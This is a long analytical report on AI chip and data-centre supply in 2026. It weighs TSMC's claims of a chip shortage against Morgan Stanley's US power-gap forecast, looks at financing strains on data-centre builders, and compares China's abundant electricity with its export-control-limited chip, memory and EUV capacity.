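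Samsung and Intel have both delayed new fabs in America. Samsung started building one in Taylor, Texas, in 2022 and planned to open it in 2024, but postponed the opening because it lacked customers. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung by the end of 2033, with production at Taylor. That is about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, although Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expected to buy more. Intel began volume production on its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's N2, in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. Earlier that year it had postponed its first Ohio fab, originally due in 2025, to 2030 or 2031.

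Samsung and Intel could still add supply before 2030, because they have finished buildings and experienced staff. The main limit is the time it takes to move a chip design to a new manufacturer. An AI chip designer that committed to one of them at the start of 2027 would probably get few chips before 2029, and yields on large dies might be poor at first.

Terafab, a chipmaking project started by Tesla and SpaceX, is at an earlier stage. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports. He left the form of any partnership open but insisted that TSMC run the plant. Separately, TSMC has sent a team to assess Texas as a site for its own expansion. If the partners agreed and began construction in mid-2027, volume production would start between mid-2029 and mid-2030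 on Wei's figure of two to three years, or in about 2032 at the pace of the second Arizona fab. Terafab is therefore unlikely to contribute much before 2030, and a plant run by newcomers would probably take longer than one run by TSMC.

The talks somewhat support Thompson's theory, since TSMC became interested in running a customer's fab once that customer planned to build one. But TSMC had already raised its budget by then, and strong demand could explain its interest just as well.

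While EUV tools are scarce, competition would also add less to total supply than Thompson expects. Samsung and Intel can offer the unused capacity of their existing tools. For anything beyond that, they and Terafab have to order EUV tools from ASML, whose planned output for 2027 and 2028 is already too small to meet its customers' demand. Each tool that Terafab gets in those years leaves one fewer for TSMC or a memory maker.

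## Late 2026: chipmakers and data-centre builders both report shortages

While TSMC was trying to build fabs faster, some analysts began to warn that its customers would not have enough data centres for the chips. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026), a Bloomberg column published on 8 October 2026, quoted Morgan Stanley analysts as writing that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". A week later TSMC said that customers wanted more chips than it could make, and that supply would be even tighter in 2027. Both TSMC and the Morgan Stanley analysts had looked at America's power supply before reaching these conclusions.

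### Morgan Stanley's 32-gigawatt gap

Morgan Stanley projected that American data centres would have 32 gigawatts less power than they need through 2028, a shortfall of about 34%, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). It estimated the need from expected chip sales, then subtracted the power developers were likely to get. Those figures imply a need of about 94 gigawatts and a supply of about 62.

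The supply already includes ways to bypass the grid. 李, in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, lists about 19 gigawatts of gas turbines and engines at data centres and 6 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, plus some power from nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines. The turbines, engines and fuel cells total about 25 gigawatts, a third of the 75 gigawatts of on-site equipment that Holbrook and colleagues found on order, so Morgan Stanley seems to expect many of those orders to arrive late or fail.

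Morgan Stanley's estimate of 62 gigawatts of total supply from 2026 to 2028 looks low. It averages about 21 gigawatts a year, but Patel expected the United States to add 24 to 26 gigawatts of facility power in 2026 alone. If both figures are right, additions would fall to 18 or 19 gigawatts a year in 2027 and 2028, even as developers try to build more. The comparison is rough because Patel counted all kinds of servers, but it suggests that either he was too optimistic about 2026 or Morgan Stanley is too pessimistic about the next two years.

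The gap is also sensitive to small errors, because it is the difference between two large forecasts:

| Gigawatts, 2026 to 2028 | Need | Supply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's estimate | 94 | 62 | 32 |
| Chip sales 20% lower | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Power supply 20% higher | 94 | 74 | 20 |
| Both | 75 | 74 | 1 |

The power forecast could easily be off by 20%. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much electricity would be available for American AI in 2030, and the country may pass the central estimate in 2026.

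Morgan Stanley expects the power gap to reach about 72 gigawatts by 2029. The gap would have to grow by 40 gigawatts in one year, although developers' total need averages only about 31 gigawatts a year until then. The forecast therefore depends on a steep rise in chip sales. If chipmakers cannot produce that many chips, much of the power gap will not appear.

In November the bank added that about 5 gigawatts of American data centres planned for 2028 might open in 2029 instead, as EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports. This doesn't necessarily widen the gap to 37 gigawatts, because the delayed buildings might have lacked electricity in 2028 anyway.

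Power is likely to stay scarce. In June Morgan Stanley's Vishwanath Tirupattur put the average lead time at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the larger kind that connects a power plant to the grid. In 2024 Epoch AI gave a lead time of two years at most. Labour may limit supply too. 李 cites a CSIS estimate that the existing workforce can build only 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas plants a year, and that the country will need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030.

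In November, Morgan Stanley called the fall in AI shares excessive and favoured Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google despite the power gap. It suggested that slower construction could support prices and make the boom last longer. The bank therefore has little reason to exaggerate the shortage to frighten investors, though it may have reason to present it as harmless.

### Stalled projects and unused assets

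Bryant also cites a finding by Currence, a market intelligence firm, that half of the large data-centre projects "announced for this year" had yet to break ground. This could mean projects that developers announced during 2026, in which case a slow start is normal because they still need permits, equipment and customers. It could also mean projects due to open in 2026, which would be much worse because even the fastest builders need most of a year. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, describes a similar finding from June that developers had started building only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. That version is more plausible as a sign of trouble, because it means that half of the sites planned for 2026 were almost certain not to open that year.

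Developers have always announced more sites than they build, so the missing sites were not necessarily holding up chips. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that companies with no previous experience are building almost half of the capacity in the American pipeline. One of them is SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank backs. It has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, much of it for OpenAI, but has only a fraction under construction and nothing in operation.

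Experienced companies have run into delays too. Oracle's tenancy at Project Jupiter in New Mexico depends on the gas pipeline that still had no approved route in August. Oracle issued a force majeure notice there, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from some obligations. In Wisconsin, according to 李, regulators restarted the approval process for transmission to Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt Project Lighthouse. Full power may not arrive until October 2028, or spring 2029 in the worst case.

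Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site summarising Bryant's analysis, reports that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service, another possible sign that chips are piling up. It does not name the companies or give the share of the total that is chips. Such a total normally includes half-finished buildings and servers that workers are still installing, so it has to be compared with what a smoothly running industry would hold.

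Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, gives costs that make this comparison possible. He is an economist at Columbia Business School, and he estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. About two-thirds pays for computing equipment and the rest for the buildings and power. Suppose the industry adds 20 gigawatts a year, as Patel expected for the United States in 2026, and has paid for half of each unfinished building on average. Amazon's managers say it usually buys servers "a few months" before a data centre enters service, so three months is a reasonable assumption:

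| Assets not in service when nothing is late | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Servers waiting for installation | 20 GW a year × ¼ year × $27 billion | about $140 billion |
| Buildings under construction for 1–2 years | 20 GW a year × 1–2 years × ½ × $14 billion | $140–280 billion |
| Total | | $280–420 billion |

The reported $350 billion falls in the middle of this range, so it is not by itself evidence of idle chips. The calculation leaves out construction in other countries and includes buildings owned by landlords, so the normal level could be somewhat higher or lower. A change over time would be better evidence, because if every server had to wait another three months, the total would rise by about $140 billion without any growth in construction.

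### TSMC's case that chips are still short

TSMC responded to doubts about power and money on its earnings call of 15 October. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports that the company reviews cloud companies' spending, data-centre construction, finances and electricity supply when it plans capacity. After this review, TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply. It saw no sign of slowing demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

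The review included the visits to American data-centre sites. According to the transcript in 张, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. This is better evidence than his claim in January, which rested largely on what the cloud companies had told him. But a visit to a large cloud company's site reveals little about whether a start-up will get power on time.

Wei had been less reassuring about electricity in early June, when he described bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). At the same news conference he said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He therefore saw no problem with power in January, listed it among several problems in June, and gave a favourable report on it in October. Throughout,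 he said that TSMC could not meet demand.

TSMC gains from this message, since customers who fear a shortage commit earlier and argue less about terms. Supply-chain sources described the October call as an increasingly explicit assertion of TSMC's bargaining power, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). Yet TSMC kept its record 2026 budget after the review, and in early December *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a further American investment. TSMC would be unlikely to make these commitments if it privately expected a third of its customers' chips to sit in storage, even allowing for the political value of building in the United States.

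The chip shortage could plausibly worsen in 2027 even though the first of the new N3 fabs is due to open that year, because a fab starts well below full output. TSMC told analysts that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage a year. It is now expanding capacity for its newest processes much faster, but orders keep rising too.

The shortage also extends beyond AI processors. TSMC said demand for CPUs to run AI agents far exceeded what it could supply, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026). If delays in building data centres forced AI chip designers to cut their orders, CPU designers could take some of the wafers. TSMC's production lines could then stay full for a while after AI processors stopped being scarce.

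### What chip buyers and Nvidia reported

Microsoft gave the clearest example of a data-centre shortage. On 28 October it lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the cut to delayed "third party capacity deliveries". According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Microsoft's Amy Hood also blamed these delays for quarterly spending below analysts' predictions, but said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply".

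The cut is only about 3% of the year's budget. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price for a complete campus, it would pay for about 120 megawatts, though it could represent much more capacity if the money was meant to cover only part of the cost. Microsoft probably postponed this spending rather than cancelled it, because companies generally record a leased data centre in their accounts when the landlord hands it over. The delays did little visible harm to its cloud business. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue from Azure, the company's cloud service, grew by 48% to $33.17 billion and beat analysts' forecasts.

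The phrase "third-party capacity" also leaves unclear whether Microsoft was short of buildings or chips. Microsoft leases empty data halls, but it also rents computing from smaller cloud companies that install their own chips. If one of those companies was late because Nvidia had not delivered its processors, Microsoft would describe the delay in the same words. A late building is the more likely explanation, given the construction delays at CoreWeave in 2025, but Hood's remark does not prove it.

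Wheatley also reports that Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licences fell by 22% from a year earlier, and that Nadella blamed weak demand for personal computers on the higher price of memory and storage. A shortage of memory chips was therefore hurting this part of Microsoft while late data centres held back another.

Amazon and Google did not cut their spending plans. Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027, and believed its cloud business could grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. Google expected to spend significantly more in 2027. In the third quarter, 65% of its technical spending went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. That is almost exactly the split in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a complete campus, so Google did not appear to be buying chips faster than it was adding data-centre space for them.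 The match could be partly a coincidence, because expensive memory raises the share that goes to servers.

Nvidia's position is harder to explain by a chip shortage alone. The company warned in its accounts that a lack of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its results. According to 李, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently described power as harder to arrange than chips or memory, and so had Hock Tan, who runs Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own AI chips. Pointing to power shifts attention away from their own deliveries, but it also signals to investors that sales may disappoint. Broadcom's forecasts suggest some caution. In March it expected AI revenue far above $100 billion in its 2027 financial year, and in September it put the figure at $115 billion.

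Nvidia is also guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to help SB Energy build its data centres, Wallstreetcn reports. If Nvidia could sell every chip to a customer with a powered building ready for it, it would have little reason to guarantee another company's rent. Another motive is to keep OpenAI as a customer, since rivals also want to supply it. But the guarantee at least shows that Nvidia is worried about where its chips will be installed over the next few years.

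### How both shortages can be real

Morgan Stanley and TSMC are partly describing different periods. Chips that TSMC starts making in mid-October 2026 will not be running in a data centre until mid-2027 or later, so its customers are short of chips for data centres that will open from then on. Morgan Stanley's main figures describe the total shortfall by 2028 and 2029. The bank did not think the power gap would materially affect its 2027 earnings forecasts for Nvidia or Broadcom, so its analysis is consistent with a chip shortage through most of 2027. However, the sentence about chips with no place to go is in the present tense, and the 2028 figures do not support a claim about the present.

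Location also explains some of the difference. The power estimate covers only the United States, while TSMC counts orders for chips that will run anywhere. Morgan Stanley recently lowered its forecast of America's share of the world's computing from 60% to 55%. At 55%, a 34% shortfall in America would leave about 19% of the world's new chips without power. Other countries could use them all only if they installed about 42% more chips than Morgan Stanley expects. Slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East, both of which 李 mentions, would make that hard. Exports could absorb part of the surplus, but probably not most of it.

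The shortages also affect different companies. Large cloud companies began arranging power years ago and now want more chips, while many start-ups have contracts for data centres they have not built. TSMC checked the first group, and much of Bryant's evidence concerns the second. Companies can trade some capacity, as SpaceX does by renting out computing at what Bryant calls astronomical rates, but they cannot easily trade chips and buildings. Nobody can use a start-up's unbuilt data centre, and a cloud company with spare power cannot always take over a rival's chips without changing its cooling and network.

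Some of the demand on both sides may also be for stock or insurance rather than for use. A buyer that expects to receive only 80 chips for every 100 it orders may order 125 to get the 100 it needs. The chipmaker then sees demand 25% above the real need, and the excess disappears as soon as deliveries improve. TSMC tries to catch such orders by visiting sites and comparing customers' plans with the buildings there, but it cannot know whether two customers expect to serve the same future demand.

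At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, and another $152 billion of leases that had not started and similar obligations. These cover energy and other supplies as well as computing equipment, and they run for several years. They are firmer than ordinary orders but still depend on expectations of future demand. Inflated orders could also distort Morgan Stanley's estimate, because if they raise its forecast of chip sales, they also raise its forecast of the electricity data centres will need.

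Finally, some of the chips that appear idle have left the factory but are not yet installed in a data hall. At shipments of 20 gigawatts a year, a normal three-month wait leaves about 5 gigawatts of servers out of service at any moment. An observer who counted them could report a huge surplus even while every operator was waiting for more chips. Of these explanations, the differences in dates and between companies probably matter most, because they don't require either side to be wrong.

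### How each shortage makes the other worse

Scarce electricity raises the value of efficient chips. A company with a fixed power supply can increase its computing only by getting more work from each watt, so it wants the newest processors, which are made in the fabs with the least spare capacity. BloombergNEF suggests that operators waiting for new sites could replace old chips in existing data centres with Nvidia's latest models.

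How much this helps depends on which input is short. At the 40% yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates, a new chip does about 2.7 times as much work per watt as one that is three years older. Take the work done by one gigawatt of those older chips as one unit:

| Use of one gigawatt of new chips | Added | Removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a new powered shell | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| In place of one gigawatt of three-year-old chips | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

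Replacing old chips with new ones gives almost two-thirds of the gain from putting the new chips in a new building, and it needs no new electricity. It is a good choice when a company has chips but no building with power for them. When chips are scarce, it wastes the old ones, which could have kept working if the new chips had gone into a new building.

The H100s that owners still rent out take up electricity and cooling that newer chips could use far more efficiently. Until TSMC can supply enough replacements, the existing power supply supports less computing than it could, and companies have to look for more sites. If chips became plentiful, replacing old ones could fill part of Morgan Stanley's gap. Replacing all the AI chips that the United States had at the end of 2025, which use perhaps 15 gigawatts, would make room by 2028 for almost half of the 32 gigawatts of stranded chips. But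 the owners would lose the old chips' computing capacity, new equipment for that much power would cost about $300 billion, and many older halls would need new cooling.

Morgan Stanley expects scarce power to favour Nvidia, because it thinks Nvidia's processors produce more output per gigawatt than ASICs, the chips that companies such as Google and Amazon have designed for their own use. A company short of power would then postpone its ASIC projects first. If buyers respond this way, more demand would shift to Nvidia, which already gets most N3 wafers. However, output per gigawatt depends on the task, and a company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin.

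A power shortage can also ease the chip shortage if it lasts long enough for buyers to cut orders. Morgan Stanley thinks suppliers of memory, optical parts and power-management chips are most at risk. When a data centre opens late, its owner first uses up the parts in stock, then orders fewer new ones, so a modest delay can reduce orders much more than use. For example, a company that uses 100 units a quarter and holds another 100 in stock may learn that it will need only 80 next quarter. If it also cuts its stock to 80, it will order only 60 units, a 40% fall in orders after a 20% fall in use. There was little sign of such cuts in late 2026, when memory prices were still rising.

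Until orders fall, scarcity raises the price of available computing. Tirupattur argues that companies with reliable computing will gain pricing power because business customers are not very sensitive to price. Bryant mentions experts who think bottlenecks help the whole industry by keeping capacity from exceeding demand. That may be true for companies with working data centres, but those still building pay inflated prices and have no computing to sell yet.

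### Whether money has become the limit

Those rising prices have used up much of the industry's cash. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, has fallen sharply. For the four largest spenders it was about $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down 70% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Only Microsoft avoided a negative figure in the third quarter:

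| Company | 2026 capital spending, July plan | October plan | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion | positive in the third quarter |

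Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the worst trading day in its history after its October results, losing almost 13% of its value. Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Chittum attributes the falls to slower growth in Google's search business and weak advertising sales at Amazon, as well as to the cost of AI. Morgan Stanley linked the later fall in AI shares to fears that the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

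A fall in share prices does not directly stop a profitable company from building. Jassy, when asked about the cost of Amazon's plans, said, "We can fund this plan." The October budgets support his claim so far. The four companies' combined planned spending was almost unchanged, and the only company that cut its budget did so because capacity arrived late. Fitzgerald thinks their spending could reach a trillion dollars in 2027. If money were already the main limit on their building, they would be reducing orders, and prices for memory and rented processors would be falling.

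Companies that depend on lenders, by contrast, may be finding it harder to borrow. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear and exasperation among the lenders who finance the boom. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, because a few very large bond sales can inflate one month's total. But Parekh also quotes a data-centre executive who told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre."

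CoreWeave shows how borrowing terms have changed. Most of its existing debt costs about 7% a year, because customers with good credit have signed contracts that cover the payments. In September, one of its data-centre bonds carried a 9.25% rate, according to Wallstreetcn. By November, buyers of its ordinary bonds, which lack that protection, wanted a return of 15 to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

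A rough calculation shows why this matters. Assume that a company borrows the full $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, replaces the computing equipment after five years and the rest after 20:

| Cost in the first year, $ billion | At 7% | At 9.25% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Wear on computing equipment | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Wear on buildings and power equipment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
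| **Total before electricity and staff** | **9.0** | **9.9** | **12.3** |

An AI cloud earns about $10 to $12 billion a year from each gigawatt. The campus can make money if it borrows at 7%, but at 15% it loses money even before it pays for electricity. The table overstates the burden, because interest falls as the company repays the loan and few companies borrow the whole cost. Still, a company that has to pay 15% probably won't start many new sites, even if it can get the chips and grid connections, because money already limits its growth.

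Physical delays, such as a late transformer, make borrowing harder because they put the lender's money at risk. If a finished campus with all its servers waits six months for power, its owner pays about $1.4 billion in interest at 7%, or $3.1 billion at 15%, and loses $5 billion or more in revenue. The owner may also lose its customer. Nscale, a London start-up, has a $44.6 billion computing contract with Anthropic, and Bryant reports that Anthropic may be able to leave without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates.

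Developers are borrowing in ways that keep debt off the cloud companies' own accounts. A separate company might borrow to build a data centre and lease it to a cloud company, whose promise to pay rent secures the loan. Meta uses a version of this for sites in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion. It is putting up 20% of the money and will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* cites analysts' estimates of $1.65 trillion in such off-balance-sheet obligations across the sector.

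Van Nieuwerburgh notes that these arrangements expand the supply of money but hide who will bear the losses. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises the world's central banks, has warned about circular financing, in which cloud companies, their suppliers and their landlords fund one another. Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent carries this risk, because OpenAI would be most likely to miss its rent if demand for AI computing fell, and Nvidia would then have to pay while its own chip sales were shrinking.

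Tighter credit would take time to reduce computing capacity. Most of the data centres opening in early 2027 already have their financing, and their owners have strong reasons to finish them. If banks refuse loans in late 2026, the sites cancelled are more likely to be ones that would have opened in 2028, the year for which Morgan Stanley forecasts a power shortage. Fewer sites would then compete for the same electricity, so the shortage would be smaller.

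## The United States and China: opposite shortages

China has plenty of the electricity that American developers are waiting for, but export controls stop it from buying the best AI chips and the tools to make them. America is short of chips too, but its companies can buy whatever TSMC can make. The controls prevent the two countries from combining American chips with Chinese electricity.

### How much faster China adds power

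In the 12 months to October 2026, China's generating capacity grew by about 409 gigawatts to 4,160 gigawatts, according to official figures in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts in 2025. US developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

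| New capacity, gigawatts | China, year to October 2026 | United States, planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 186 | 43 |
| Wind | 118 | 12 |
| Other power plants | 105 | 6 |
| Batteries | – | 24 |
| **Total** | **409** | **86** |

The Chinese figures are net of closures, while the American ones are gross and leave out rooftop solar panels, so the comparison is approximate.

The totals also don't show how dependable the new plants are. Dependable supply can be roughly estimated by counting solar panels at 10% of their capacity, wind farms at 34% and everything else at 80%, close to the ratings PJM has used. By this estimate, China added about 143 gigawatts, while the United States would add 13 gigawatts without its batteries, or 37 if every battery counted in full. China is therefore adding four to eleven times as much, but its lead is smaller relative to the size of its grid because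 its peak demand is about twice America's.

Much of China's dependable power supply comes from plants that can run at any hour. Renewables made up 70.7% of the capacity it added from January to April 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s national energy administration calls for stronger measures to boost new-energy consumption* (2026). The non-renewable remainder, roughly 31 gigawatts, is about five times the gas capacity that American developers planned to add in all of 2026.

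China also seems to have some spare generating capacity. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. In Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026), the energy economist Lin Boqiang says the falling hours show that generators can cope with summer peaks. The decline is weaker evidence than he suggests, because solar and wind plants run for fewer hours than coal plants and lower the average as their share grows.

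In a 2024 interview, Patel said that China could build a gigawatt data centre in perhaps six months, and that one of its aluminium smelters drew more than five gigawatts. Nobody has tested the six-month claim, but the two claims help explain why he thought chips were the only input America could use to hold back Chinese AI.

### What is known about Chinese chip output

Huawei sells most of China's own AI processors under the name Ascend. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes them on a 7-nanometre process, two generations behind N3. Neither company publishes production figures or the share of dies that work.

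Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) reports a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of the market by the end of the year. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips as a whole to reach 90%.

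These shares are a poor measure of output, because they rise whenever imports fall. If China bought 50 domestic chips and 50 foreign ones, and controls cut the foreign ones to 5, the domestic share would rise from 50% to 91% with no increase in domestic chips. Growth rates can mislead too. Hart reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, rose by nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. At Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that revenue would buy about 6 megawatts of hardware.

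Huawei's own statements are better evidence of a shortage, because a company that wants to show it can manage without American technology has little reason to invent one. In September, Huawei moved the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Huawei also needs more silicon for each unit of computing. Hart puts the Ascend 910C at 60 to 70% of an H100's performance when running language models. The 910C joins two dies in one package, while the H100 has one, so Huawei uses about three dies to match one of Nvidia's (2 ÷ 0.65). Patel thinks Huawei is concentrating on packaging because it can improve packaging faster than SMIC can shrink its transistors.

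Low yields make this worse. SMIC has no EUV tools, so it prints fine patterns with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. This light has a longer wavelength, so SMIC has to expose the most detailed layers several times with shifted masks, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes tool time and can add defects. In the simple yield model, raising the defect density from 0.10 to 0.20 per square centimetre cuts the yield of a large AI die from 45% to 20%.

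### Memory may be the tighter limit

Wccftech reports that HBM limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do, and that the company has relied on Samsung memory stockpiled before the export controls. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would be enough for about 875,000 processors with eight stacks each. A stockpile that size lasts a year or two, but the controls prevent Huawei from refilling it.

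CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is supposed to replace it. According to Digital Today, CXMT plans to devote 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM3, which is two generations behind the HBM4 in Rubin. That is 720,000 wafers a year, which would support about 4 gigawatts of Rubin systems at Patel's rate of 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt. The actual figure would probably be lower, since CXMT is new to HBM and its early yields are likely to be low.

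The plan is also running late. CXMT first aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but it had not placed orders for mass production when Wccftech published *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. It then moved its target to the end of the year. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, which could be old stock, a smuggler or a domestic supplier that outsiders have not identified.

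Notebookcheck reports that CXMT finishes cleanrooms in 12 months, about half the usual time. But ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* traces China's difficulty in making HBM to the memory dies, the base die beneath them and the packaging that joins the stack, each of which becomes a problem at a different generation.

### Using more electricity to make up for older chips

A country with cheap power can run less efficient chips and accept the larger electricity bill. Suppose an older-process chip does a quarter as much work per watt as the newest chips, and a wafer of them supports 12 kilowatts of equipment instead of 18 because fewer of its dies are usable. The figures for the older chips are invented, because Huawei publishes no comparable measurements.

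| For the same computation | Newest chips | Older-process chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work per watt | 1 | 0.25 |
| Critical IT power | 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Equipment supported by one wafer | 18 kW | 12 kW |
| Processor wafers needed | 55,000 | 333,000 |

The older cluster needs 3 more gigawatts of critical IT power, or 4.2 gigawatts of facility power. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $2.2 billion a year, while a gigawatt of up-to-date computing rents for about $10 billion. A buyer who can't get the newest chips might willingly pay for the extra electricity. The extra power would take about 3% of the dependable capacity China added in a year, but 11 to 30% of what the United States planned to add.

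The wafers are harder to find. The cluster needs six times as many, and if yields halved it would need twelve times as many while using no more electricity. It also needs more HBM, because each additional processor carries its own stacks. Suppose the country has 4 gigawatts of critical IT power set aside for these chips:

| Older-process wafers a year | Power they could use | Computing, in gigawatts of newest chips | Gain from 1 GW more power |
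|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2 GW | 0.3 | 0 |
| 333,000 | 4 GW | 1.0 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 6 GW | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Extra electricity helps only a country in the last row, which has more chips than it can power. Huawei's complaint about supply suggests that China is closer to the first row.

The disadvantage of older chips also depends on the task. Patel says that Blackwell can be about 20 times faster than the H100 generation when some large models must respond quickly, because its chips exchange data much faster. Both generations use the same process node. Huawei could therefore close part of the gap with better networking, but a Chinese cluster with slow links could need far more than four times the power.

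### How export controls created the shortage

Export controls, rather than late fab orders, caused China's chip shortage. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV tool to China, and no EUV tool has entered the country since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020. Later controls cut off the most advanced DUV tools, Nvidia's best processors and foreign HBM.

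China had the money and the will to buy chipmaking tools, and it imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to machines stockpiled from ASML rather than to a domestic breakthrough. China made up 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

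The same article describes the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026 that would also ban servicing of the DUV tools already in the main Chinese fabs. The ban could reduce current output as well as future growth, because every advanced chip China makes depends on those tools.

The controls have also given Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share was only 18% for lithography, and those tools were mostly for older processes and packaging. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five immersion DUV tools in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers limited the first batch, so further controls could disrupt production of even these domestic machines.

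### When China might have its own EUV tools

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips. Forecasts of what comes next range over more than a decade, partly because they describe different milestones:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
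|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel | Working tools, but few of them | 2030 |
| UBS | China develops EUV tools | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial 5-nanometre production | 2037–2044 |

The first two dates come from Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, and the UBS view from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

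AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its dates on ASML's history. It first measured the time from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020, which was 23 years. China's effort could have started in 2015 or 2021, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044. The group's second method treats the 2025 prototype as equivalent to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometre production, which gives 2037 to 2039.

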